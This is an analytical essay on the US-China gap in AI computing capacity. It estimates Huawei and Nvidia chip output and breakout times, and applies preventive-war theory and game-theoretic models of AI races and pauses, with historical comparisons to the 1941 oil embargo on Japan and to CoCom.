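Horinger's estimated capacity is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other Chinese sites examined are likely to match or slightly exceed it. Horinger has 7% of the estimated capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026 combined (about 690,000). Filling a site that size would take all of Huawei's production for 15 months at its 2026 rate.

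### Turning the gap into months

If a country's compute doubles every 12 months, a simple formula gives its breakout time in months:

breakout time = 12 × log2(required compute ÷ usable compute)

The logarithm is the number of doublings the country still needs. Suppose the United States has 100 units, China has 10, and superintelligence takes 200. The United States needs one doubling, which takes 12 months. China needs 4.3 doublings, which take 52 months, so it finishes 40 months later.

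A single AI project may be able to use much less compute than its country has. Suppose Beijing pools 80% of China's stock in one project, while American companies keep competing and the largest has 20% of the US stock. The Chinese project then has 8 units of compute and the American one has 20. Breakout would take the Chinese project 56 months and the American one 40, so China's lag would fall from 40 months to 16.

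Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, but that amount cancels out when you subtract one country's breakout time from the other's. The difference, or lag, is the doubling time multiplied by log2 of the ratio between the two countries' usable compute. If superintelligence took 2,000 units instead of 200, both countries would need another 40 months and the lag would be the same.

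Recent growth has been faster than one doubling a year. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, measured the world's total stock since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, measured the chips sold each quarter since 2024. Putting both rates and both national ratios into the formula gives these lags:

| Usable compute | US-to-China ratio in total stock | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months |
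|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries use everything | 7 to 1 | 20 months | 25 months |
| Both countries use everything | 9 to 1 | 22 months | 29 months |
| China pools 80%, largest US project has 20% | 7 to 1 | 6 months | 7 months |
| China pools 80%, largest US project has 20% | 9 to 1 | 8 months | 11 months |

Faster growth shortens the lag because compute then takes less time to grow by a given ratio. Pooling compute affects the lag more than either the growth rate or the ratio does. The lags of 6 to 11 months apply if Beijing has taken over its industry and Washington has left American companies to compete. If Washington launched a dash itself, it would presumably pool American compute too, and China would be about two years behind.

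If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a Chinese project that pooled 80% of the country's stock would have about 9% as much as America's total. China would lead only if every American project were smaller than that. A single American site could be, since Colossus 2 has about 5% as much capacity as Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone, but a company can own several sites. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* found that the United States would stay ahead through 2027 even if China centralized almost all its compute and American companies barely centralized theirs.

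A simple count of China's chips also understates how hard they are to pool, because they are spread across many data centers and Huawei's chips run different software from Nvidia's. In a training run split between distant sites, the chips would spend much of their time waiting for data, though thousands of separate experiments would be slowed less.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that both stocks grow at the same rate, since China's would probably grow more slowly once it lost its foreign suppliers. In the nine-to-one case, with a target of twice the current US stock, the United States reaches the target in 7 months because its stock doubles every 7 months. China needs 4.2 doublings, which take 29 months at the American rate but 50 months if its stock doubles only once a year, so its lag grows from 22 months to 43.

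Better algorithms shorten the lag because they reduce the compute that the task requires. If they halved that requirement every 12 months in both countries, while chips doubled every 7 months, the lag at nine to one would shrink from 22 months to 14. But if American developers had algorithms twice as efficient as China's and kept them secret, China would need one more doubling. The formula also omits electricity, which China has in abundance, and the loss of Taiwanese supply, which would slow American growth.

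### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The two countries are much closer in the quality of their models than in compute. Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months, roughly in line with what Chan told Congress. That is a smaller lead than one might expect if China has a seventh or a ninth of America's compute.

One reason is that a single model takes only part of a country's compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have less effect on individual training runs than on a whole ecosystem. A Chinese company can put most of its chips into one large run and produce a competitive model, but it has fewer left for experiments and serving customers. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint.

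According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia hardware and use domestic chips mostly to run the finished models. The quality of their models is therefore weak evidence of what China could train on Huawei chips alone.

Developers also learn from each other's algorithmic progress, which means getting the same performance from less compute, such as through a better model design or training method. Finding such an improvement may take hundreds of failed experiments, but once the discoverer publishes the method, a rival with far fewer chips can copy it in a few successful ones. Some developers also release their models' weights, which others can study and adapt. Epoch expects this openness to help Huawei too, because Chinese labs tend to publish their work and may share design details that help Huawei improve its software.

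Distillation can copy a stronger model's abilities even if that model is closed, because it needs only the model's answers to many questions (and its reasoning, if that is visible). The stronger model's owner has already done the expensive work of finding out how to produce good answers. Parrack warns that distillation, stolen weights and copied algorithmic secrets could together wipe out much or all of the American lead overnight.

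In a dash for advanced AI, the US could prevent distillation by keeping its newest models inside a few guarded buildings. Chinese spies might still steal a model, but China has fewer chips, so it could run fewer copies than the US could.

The number of copies matters more as AI takes over AI research, because a developer can then turn extra chips into extra AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some research steps have to wait for others.

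A modest difference in speed can turn a short lag into a long one. Suppose a Chinese lab starts six months behind and the American lab needs another 12 months to reach superintelligence. The Chinese lab has to make 18 months' worth of American progress. At 1/1.9 of the American lab's speed, that takes 34 months, so it finishes 22 months after the Americans. (The match with one of the lags in the table is a coincidence.) If AI sped up research only slightly, or if China stole each advance as it was made, the lag would stay closer to six months.

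A Chinese leader could therefore conclude from the models that China is keeping up, or from compute that it would lose a race in which nobody shared anything. The second conclusion supplies a motive for preventive attack, and it depends on a forecast about automated research that neither country has yet been able to test fully.

### Whether the gap is widening

The gap per chip is widening, from about seven times in 2026 to as much as 17.5 times in 2027. Whether the gap in total output also widens depends on the starting point. Epoch estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, when Nvidia will make nearly 100 million. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's 2026 output would have been about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's, so on that basis the gap halves by 2028. But Huawei will actually produce about a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia in 2026, because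 it also has foreign HBM and chips with slower memory. Without either of those, the gap would quadruple by 2028. The actual change will probably fall between the two, since Huawei can keep using slower memory and smugglers will presumably keep bringing in some HBM.

Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) couldn't close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could buy at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then, weak processors would limit Huawei almost as much as scarce memory. Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte grows from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's.

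The gap in total stock would also grow for a while if China had to rely on its own factories. In a simple example, the United States starts with 90 units and China with 10. The American stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, the rate Emberson measured worldwide, and China adds one unit for every 25 that the United States adds. After a year, the totals are 297 and 18. The ratio has gone from 9 to 16, and the lag given by the formula has gone from 22 months to 28. Large sales of American chips to China would change this quickly. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own industry could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

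China's domestic chip production is unlikely to close the gap before the mid-2030s. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, China's memory industry expands enough for Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make seven times as many if its output had stopped growing in 2028. If its output doubled every year after 2028, reaching 400 million in 2030, it would make 22 to 33 times as many. In that case the gap would have shrunk by a factor of 3 to 4.5 since 2028, and at that pace Huawei would catch up between 2034 and 2036. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says Beijing has a similar expectation and has allowed about ten years to catch up in chip production while following closely behind American models.

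Even if China matched Nvidia's yearly output, it would still have a smaller stock of chips than the US for some years. The Chinese government can wait for its factories if it expects superintelligence around 2040, but not if it expects superintelligence by 2030, because the factories would be ready too late.

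## What formal models say about a widening gap

A Chinese leader who expects superintelligence to arrive before China's chip factories catch up will expect China to be weak when it matters most. Political scientists have a standard theory of what declining states do in that position, and economists and philosophers have more recently modeled AI races and pauses. These models can show what would have to be true for a wider gap to make Beijing or Washington act first, but they use invented or borrowed numbers, so they can't forecast what either will do.

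### Why a declining state might fight

War is hard to explain because it destroys things that both sides want. Two governments that agree on each side's odds of winning could divide what they are disputing according to those odds and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach such a deal. They may have secrets about their strength or resolve and a motive to bluff, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, which is called the commitment problem.

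Fearon traces preventive war to the commitment problem. The rising state could avoid being attacked today by promising restraint later, but it can't make that promise believable. The declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept. In this account, neither side misreads the other, and the declining state doesn't expect to be attacked later. Beijing would therefore only need to expect American demands that it could no longer refuse, even if it didn't believe that the United States would use superintelligence to invade China or destroy its nuclear weapons. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons for war to superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the more dangerous one.

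An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, and a war later with probability q. War costs it d per period. It values each period at 0.9 of the one before, so an income of 1 in every period is worth 10 in total (1 ÷ 0.1). If it fights today, it can expect:

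(p − d) ÷ 0.1

If it waits, the most the rising state can offer today is the entire prize, worth 1. After that, the rising state will leave it only what it could have won by fighting, which is q − d per period, or nothing if the war would cost more than it was worth. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

1 + 0.9 × max(q − d, 0) ÷ 0.1

The declining state fights if the first amount is larger than the second.

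| Chance of winning today (p) | Chance later (q) | Cost of war (d) | Value of fighting | Most that waiting can be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.35 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

The declining state attacks in the first case, even though it would probably lose. It does not attack in the second case because its decline is too small, or in the third because the cost of war is too high. If its chance of winning today is 40%, a cost of 0.3 or more rules out war, however steep the decline.

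The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the chance of winning fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in six steps of 0.05, and war still cost 0.2, the state would prefer to wait at every step, even though the total decline is the same as in the first case. The chip gap is widening over years, so by itself it looks more like the six small steps. A sudden drop would have to come from AI that automates AI research and turns a lead in compute into a lead in power within months.

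Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the same condition explains several kinds of war. Fighting breaks out when power shifts in a single period by more than peace would save. Powell measures what peace saves by the fraction of the prize that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20% and both states care almost as much about the future as the present, they fight only if the declining state's chance of winning will drop by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize, no drop is large enough to cause fighting.

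Powell's version is more peaceful than Fearon's. With the numbers from the first row of the table and 20% of the prize destroyed, fighting is worth 3.2 to the declining state and waiting is worth up to 3.52, so it accepts peace. The main difference is that after the shift, the declining state makes the offers and keeps whatever peace saves in Powell's version, while the rising state does in Fearon's. A United States with superintelligence would presumably set the terms, so Fearon's version is closer to what Beijing would fear.

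### How well the theory fits AI

Both models assume that each state is a single rational actor interested only in its average outcome, that the two states agree on the odds, and that power shifts for reasons neither controls. They also assume that war settles the matter permanently, which fits an attack on an AI project badly because destroying a data center doesn't destroy the knowledge of how to build one. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a similar objection to the theory in general, that it doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. If sabotage delayed an American project by two years, China would face the same decline afterwards, so the benefits during those two years alone would have to justify the attack.

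The cost of war depends on the form of the attack. China would lose far more in a nuclear exchange than it could gain, so the model predicts that it would not start one. China might lose little from covert sabotage, but that doesn't make sabotage attractive immediately. In the example, cutting the cost of war from 0.2 to 0.05 only lowers the decline needed to trigger a war from about 9 percentage points to about 7, because a low-cost attack is also a useful threat to hold in reserve.

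This matters for mutual assured AI malfunction, the deterrence regime that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. If Chinese hackers could disable an American project just as easily next year, despite the chip gap, China's q has not fallen, and Beijing can wait, provided it believes its future leaders would carry out the threat. Fearon notes that a declining state able to commit itself to fighting later would not need to fight now. Beijing would have more reason to attack early if it expected American data centers to become much harder to sabotage, for instance because AI had improved their defenses.

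Fearon argues that in 1914 fear of Russia's growth, in combination with other causes, made German leaders more willing to risk war. He doesn't claim that decline alone is enough to cause war. A wide chip gap might likewise have little effect in calm times but make Beijing take more risks in a crisis over another issue.

### Controls affect both countries' motives

Without export controls, China might gain on the United States, which would make Washington the declining side. Controls slow China's rise and so weaken Washington's motive to strike first, but they also give Beijing a stronger motive to do so by making China's relative decline steeper.

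The same formula shows how the two effects combine. In one example, China has a 0.4 probability of winning a war today, the United States has a 0.6 probability, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.2 per period. The United States would do better to fight now if China's chance were going to rise above about 0.47, and China would do better to fight now if its chance were going to fall below about 0.31. Between those values, neither has a reason to attack. In this example, controls that hold China's chance near 0.4 avert a preventive war by the United States, but controls that push it down to 0.1 provoke one by China.

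The theory also suggests a remedy. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain from giving away some of its new strength, since this may save it from being attacked. European powers once did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. Selling chips to China would be a modern equivalent. Chips suit this purpose because a government can license them in small lots. Powell shows that bargaining over a source of power breaks down when a single concession shifts the balance abruptly, as the loss of a strategic mountain pass might, but that small concessions with small effects needn't lead to war. Washington also couldn't take chips back once they were delivered.

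Giving away chips would also reduce the lead that Anthropic and others want for safety reasons. The theory does not account for this drawback, because the only danger it models is war.

### What each side can see

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) disputes the assumption that power shifts by itself. Monteiro observes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that economic growth rarely changes the balance of power quickly. Most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power. If rivals can see that decision, they can threaten to attack before the investment makes the state stronger, so the state doesn't invest. Peace therefore holds when investment is fully visible, but when it is hidden, a state may be tempted to present its rivals with a fait accompli. The rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence, possibly when the state isn't investing at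 all.

Beijing can follow the size of the chip gap fairly well, because Washington publishes its export rules and satellites can photograph data centers, as they did at Horinger. It would be much harder for Beijing to see whether American companies had pooled their chips for a dash, or whether their models had begun to speed up research. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, the dangerous investment is the decision to dash, which a government could hide. A wide chip gap makes a dash easier to hide, because the leader could dash with a smaller share of its chips.

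Uncertainty could also delay an attack. A government that doesn't know how close its rival is to superintelligence may prefer to wait for better information, because most suspicious projects won't succeed soon. But it can wait only if it trusts itself to notice the final stage in time to act.

### How long a pause could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to a model of breakout time. Gan asks how long a leading country and a follower could keep an agreement to pause AI development if either might secretly resume it. The two countries are generic, but the scenario comes from the AI Futures Project's work on the United States and China.

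The follower progresses by doing its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows, and by copying the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap shrinks. A follower six months behind therefore needs more than six months to catch a leader that has stopped.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the gap is 600 points and the follower at first gains 100 a month, 80 by copying and 20 from its own research. Once the gap has halved, copying adds only 40 a month, so the follower gains 60. Near the end, it gains little more than the 20 from its own research. Catching up takes about 12 months.

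Gan took the 12-month figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated that copying would have to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress to produce them.

If both countries have paused and the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time a restart takes. In Gan's main example, restarting is immediate, so the window is 12 months on the first day.

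The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. They stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more compute. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two, although the visible gap between the two countries' models would not have changed.

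#### What monitoring has to achieve

Gan gives each country four payoffs to find out how short the window can become. A successful secret breakout is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5, an open race 1.0, and staying paused while the other side breaks out 0.6. A country whose secret breakout is detected in time ends up in an open race.

If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheater within the window, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as obeying. When the window is shorter, inspectors have to work faster to reach 32%, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed prices, monitoring reaches this limit when the window falls to 6.89 months.

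In the main example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. It would last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could never start if monitoring cost twice as much. Faster growth in compute would also shorten the agreement, to 10.9 months if compute doubled every three months. For comparison, the AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

Gan calls these inputs illustrative and writes that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control. A higher risk of catastrophe doesn't necessarily make the agreement work better. In the scenario he borrows, an open race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leader would at first rather stay paused than restart if the other side cheated. Its threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made a race less deadly. In this scenario, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

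#### What a chip gap does to the American window

Equal compute would leave the leader much less time. A follower that was six months behind, had as many chips as the leader and copied nothing would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement under Gan's price assumptions. The follower would need less than six months because it would have more compute than the leader had when making the same progress.

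Gan gives a formula for how long a follower takes to catch up if it copies nothing, an assumption that might be roughly right if the leader kept its methods secret. He assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so nine times as much compute makes research three times as fast. The table below shows the formula's catch-up times, in months, for different chip gaps. The last column shows how long an agreement could last at his monitoring prices.

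| Leader's compute advantage | Catch-up time at the start | After a 12-month pause | After a 24-month pause | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | never starts |
| 4 to 1 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 9 to 1 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 10 |
| 25 to 1 | 15.6 | 9.5 | 5.4 | 19 |

The higher estimate of the current gap in total stock is 9 to 1, and the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 is roughly 25 to 1. If the gap in total stock widened to 25 to 1, the United States would gain almost five months to respond to a Chinese breakout. This supports the view that a wide gap is safer, since a leader with more time can tolerate more uncertainty.

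Chips matter less when the follower can copy the leader. In Gan's main example, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, and cutting its research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, while halving its rate of copying adds 2.9 months. On these figures, the United States would gain more from protecting its labs against espionage than from tightening chip controls.

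That comparison depends heavily on the follower being a weak researcher. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. The estimates of total compute put China's stock at 11% to 14% of America's. By Gan's square-root rule, a country with 11% would do research at about 33% of the leader's speed, compared with 13% for his follower. Gan also tried stronger followers that copy less but are still keeping pace when the pause begins. A follower at 27% of the leader's speed needs 9.1 months to catch up, and one at 42% needs 7.6. China would fall between those two cases, so the American window would be shorter than 12 months. China's own research, which is limited by its chip supply, would also matter more.

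A leader that is overtaken can also still win. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower passes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches the top level of AI first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. A Chinese breakout would be decisive only if Beijing could do something important with a temporary lead.

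#### The window Beijing would worry about

All these catch-up times concern how long the leader has to respond to the follower. Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. This is the important window for China, because it is how long Beijing would have to respond to an American dash.

Gan tests an alternative assumption, that an American breakout becomes decisive after as much progress as the leader would make in its first 12 months at full speed. Because compute keeps growing, the leader could make that progress in 7 months after a one-year pause and in 3.9 months after a two-year pause. China's window is then shorter than America's, and the agreement ends after 12.4 months instead of 18.9.

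Even this version leaves out how the chip gap affects what China could do with its time. In Gan's game, a country that catches a cheater restarts its own program, which makes the contest even again, so each side can expect half of the control over AI. With a ninth of America's compute, China would probably expect less than half. The agreement lasts 10.8 months if China's expected share is 45% and only 2.9 months if it is 40%, because China gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat.

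With Gan's payoffs, no agreement can begin if China's share falls to 35%. Below a third, China would rather stay paused than restart, because a race would add cost and risk and win it too little. Washington could then break out openly without fear that China would race in response, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Gan acknowledges that a wider lead might both give the leader more time and improve its chances of winning, but his model doesn't connect the two effects.

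His game also has no sabotage or war, since a country can only pause or develop AI. If the chip gap were wide enough to make a Chinese restart pointless, the threat of an attack would be the main remaining deterrent to an American dash.

#### What a lead buys the leader

Gan also quantifies the claim that a leader with a large lead can be careful without losing it. In his simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. The leader can pause alone for up to 12 months without being overtaken, and if it uses all of that time for safety research, the chance falls to 29%. Halving the follower's rate of copying would allow a 15-month pause and lower the chance to 18%.

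These results assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top level of AI, perhaps because that country uses its AI to stop the follower. If the follower carries on, a 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. So the leader's caution makes the world much safer only if the leader can stop China afterwards, and the prospect of being stopped would give Beijing a reason to attack beforehand.

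### Racing when the two sides are close

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the last step of a race between two identical players. Each can deploy AGI now or let the other go first. The player that deploys pays an investment cost. That player wins the prize if the AGI is safe, but if it is unsafe, both players suffer the same disaster.

Suppose the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it reduces a player's payoff by 1, and a disaster reduces each player's payoff by 20. If the alternative is that nobody deploys, deploying is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 6.25. But a player that expects its rival to deploy faces the same 20% risk of disaster whether it goes first or second, so going first is better whenever the prize is worth more than 1.25. Between 1.25 and 6.25, both players rush to deploy even though each expects to end up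 worse off than if neither did. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a disaster raises the upper limit to 11.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the region.

The incentive to go first is stronger when a player thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If it puts those chances at 80% and 70%, then in this example it will want to go first even if the prize is worth nothing.

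The result depends on the assumption that the rival is about to deploy anyway. If neither side would deploy for some years, waiting would avoid the risk, and the size of that risk would matter again. Tan contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon built for RAND, in which the players choose before the race has started. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first.

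Tan's players are identical, so his equations contain no gap, and he discusses one only in words. If monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the competition and concentrate on safety. But if a lagging country learned that its rival was close to success, it might deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. To do that, the lagging country would need a system to deploy, and a China whose breakout time was years longer than America's might not have one ready.

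### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) does include a gap. Two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version a safe loss is worth nothing. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which harms everyone. The main variable is how bad that loss of control would be compared with the value of winning.

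Roussel and colleagues derive how bad losing control must be before each state prefers to pause. The table below applies their formulas with their lower setting for technological uncertainty. A value of 2 means losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good.

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, when they are level | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
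| Leader with a 90% chance of winning | always | above 1.0 |
| Laggard with a 10% chance of winning | above 3.7 | above 16.8 |

When the value is 2 and the states are level, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise. If one state instead has a 90% chance of winning, it pauses whatever the other does, but the laggard races. The wider gap therefore makes the leader more careful but rules out a mutual pause. When the value is 1.2, the wider gap is an improvement, because both states race when they are level and only the laggard races when the gap is wide.

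The laggard races because it stands to gain a lot at little risk. If the leader has paused, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The risk is small because the laggard's own carelessness causes a disaster only if it wins. Roussel and colleagues also assume that racing gives both states the same boost. That assumption is doubtful if chip controls cause the gap, since a laggard can skip safety tests but can't train a model on chips it doesn't have.

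### Where the models agree

In Tan's model and in Roussel and colleagues' model, rivals are most likely to race when they are nearly level. In Gan's model, nearly level rivals have the least time to catch each other cheating. A wider gap gives the leader room to be careful. But all the papers also give the weaker side some reason to act as the gap widens, although Tan argues this only in the text and doesn't derive it from the model. The papers therefore support both the case for a large lead and the concern that it could prompt the weaker side to act.

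The models differ on how fear of AI itself affects governments. In Roussel and colleagues' model, governments pause if they think losing control of AI would be bad enough. In Tan's, that fear makes no difference near the end of the race. In Gan's, too much fear can undermine an agreement, because a frightened government won't restart its program to punish a cheater.

The models also differ in the choices open to the weaker side. It can race or wait in the three AI models, and fight or concede in Fearon's and Powell's. China would have all of these options. If chip controls make Beijing more anxious to stop an American lead and less able to race against it, an attack becomes more attractive relative to racing. But Beijing would prefer an attack to doing nothing only if the conditions in Fearon's and Powell's models also held: its decline was sudden, the losses from attacking were bearable,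 and the attack had lasting effects.

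## What past embargoes and nuclear programmes show

In December 1941 Japan attacked the United States, less than five months after the US had cut off Japan's oil, even though the US had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity. This is probably the closest precedent for a weaker state going to war because an embargo was shrinking its power.

### Japan's oil

*Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan imported 90% of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States. Washington began restricting exports to Japan in 1940, starting with aviation fuel and scrap iron, but still allowed ordinary oil. President Roosevelt expected a full cutoff to drive Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), the only other convenient source large enough to meet its needs.

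When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japanese buyers now needed an export license from one department and a permit from another to release their money. Roosevelt meant to keep some oil flowing and tighten the supply occasionally. Officials who wanted a harder line, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every application, and Roosevelt let the result stand when he found out in August. Britain and the Netherlands also imposed freezes, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade. On Record's account, licensing officials turned a limited measure into a total one, whereas Lehmann (2009) considers the embargo the deliberate product of a policy dating from soon after the First World War. What Record describes could also happen with chips, since BIS decides license by license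 how much China gets.

Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, so it would use a quarter to a third of its supply during six months of talks. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, the navy's chief told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. In September the head of the Planning Board warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict civilian rationing.

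Japan's leaders set their deadlines with this in mind. On September 6 they agreed to finish preparing for war by early October, and to choose war if diplomacy looked hopeless by then. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a postwar study by former Japanese officers, includes minutes of an October 12 meeting at which Prime Minister Konoye wanted to keep negotiating, while the army and navy ministers objected to long talks that might end in war anyway. Konoye resigned four days later. His successor, Hideki Tojo, had officials study the alternatives again, including a later attack and more synthetic oil. The government considered enduring the embargo even if talks failed, but decided to fight if there was no agreement by about the beginning of December. Japan's last offer was to withdraw from southern Indochina if trade resumed, but Washington wanted it out of China as well.

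Few of these men expected to win a long war. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, predicted in 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. The historian Eri Hotta found that almost all the top leaders privately feared a catastrophic defeat, according to HistoryNet. But they also feared what would follow if they gave in. A Japan that left China would still depend on American oil, and Record asks what would have stopped Washington from demanding Manchuria and Korea next. This commitment problem helps explain why Acheson misjudged Japan. He thought no rational Japanese could believe that attacking the United States would bring anything but disaster. He was right about the disaster, but Japan's leaders attacked despite fearing it.

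### Trade expectations and the objections

The political scientist Dale Copeland generalized from cases like this one. His trade-expectations theory holds that leaders' choices between peace and war depend more on expected future trade than on current trade. A state that expects good access to foreign goods and markets has a reason to keep the peace, while one that expects to lose vital trade foresees economic and then military decline and becomes more willing to fight.

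In one of Copeland's examples, a state's economy would produce 100 units without trade. Trade raises this to 110, but the economy specializes and comes to rely on imports, so a cutoff would leave it with 85. If its leaders expect a cutoff, they compare the outcome they expect from war with 85 units. In a forum on Copeland's book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), Patrick Shea objected that the economy could readjust and return to 100, so the loss would be temporary, and that the theory doesn't specify how far ahead leaders look. China is making that adjustment now by building its own chip industry, though probably too slowly for a leader who expects superintelligence by 2030.

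Shea also asked why Japan waited until the oil had stopped if it was driven by fear of losing trade. Copeland's theory can probably survive this objection, because Japan's stockpile meant that most of the harm was still to come. Benjamin Fordham's criticism of Copeland's sample is harder to answer. Copeland examined 40 crises and wars between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7% of his cases, but he left out rivals that stayed at peace, so the sample can't show how often states expect to lose trade and don't fight. Fordham adds that assassinations and other pressures had removed moderates from Japanese politics, and that different leaders might have chosen differently.

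Historians put more weight on Japan's aims before the embargo. Morton traces Japan's plan to expand into Southeast Asia to an army program that became government policy in 1936. On July 2, 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and America. Dower (2023) calls the attack a "war of choice" that Japan presented as a necessity. Kingston's *A High-Stakes Gamble*, a review of Hotta's history, cites motives including resentment of Western racism and the belief that leaving China would dishonor the soldiers who had died there. Japan's ambitions therefore predated the embargo, but the embargo does help explain the timing of the attack, because the army and navy agreed on their first joint plan to attack the Western powers only in August, after the oil had stopped.

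Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, criticise studies like Copeland's for not explaining where expectations about trade come from. For chips, the main source is US export policy. Copeland (2022) reached the same conclusion in *When Trade Leads to War*. He warned in August 2022 that Beijing might decide to take Taiwan if it suspected that Washington would cut off its supply of Taiwanese chips, and he advised American officials to promise that the supply would continue. Two months later, the United States restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. China has not attacked in the four years since, which counts somewhat against Copeland's theory, although it can still buy many less advanced Taiwanese chips.

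### Four decades of CoCom

The longest embargo on advanced technology ended without a war between the two sides. The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom began work in January 1950, according to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. Its members met weekly, according to Michael Mastanduno's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (Texas National Security Review, 2025). They could also approve exceptions, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, counts those for computers separately. The committee dissolved in 1994.

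The Soviet Union responded to the CoCom embargo by copying, stealing and smuggling. It modeled a family of computers on IBM's System/360, and in the 1980s it obtained milling machines from Toshiba that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. It still fell further behind in computing, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that CoCom worked. The same article describes the embargo on China as stricter, partly to punish it for fighting in Korea, so in that case the tightest controls were a result of war rather than a cause of it.

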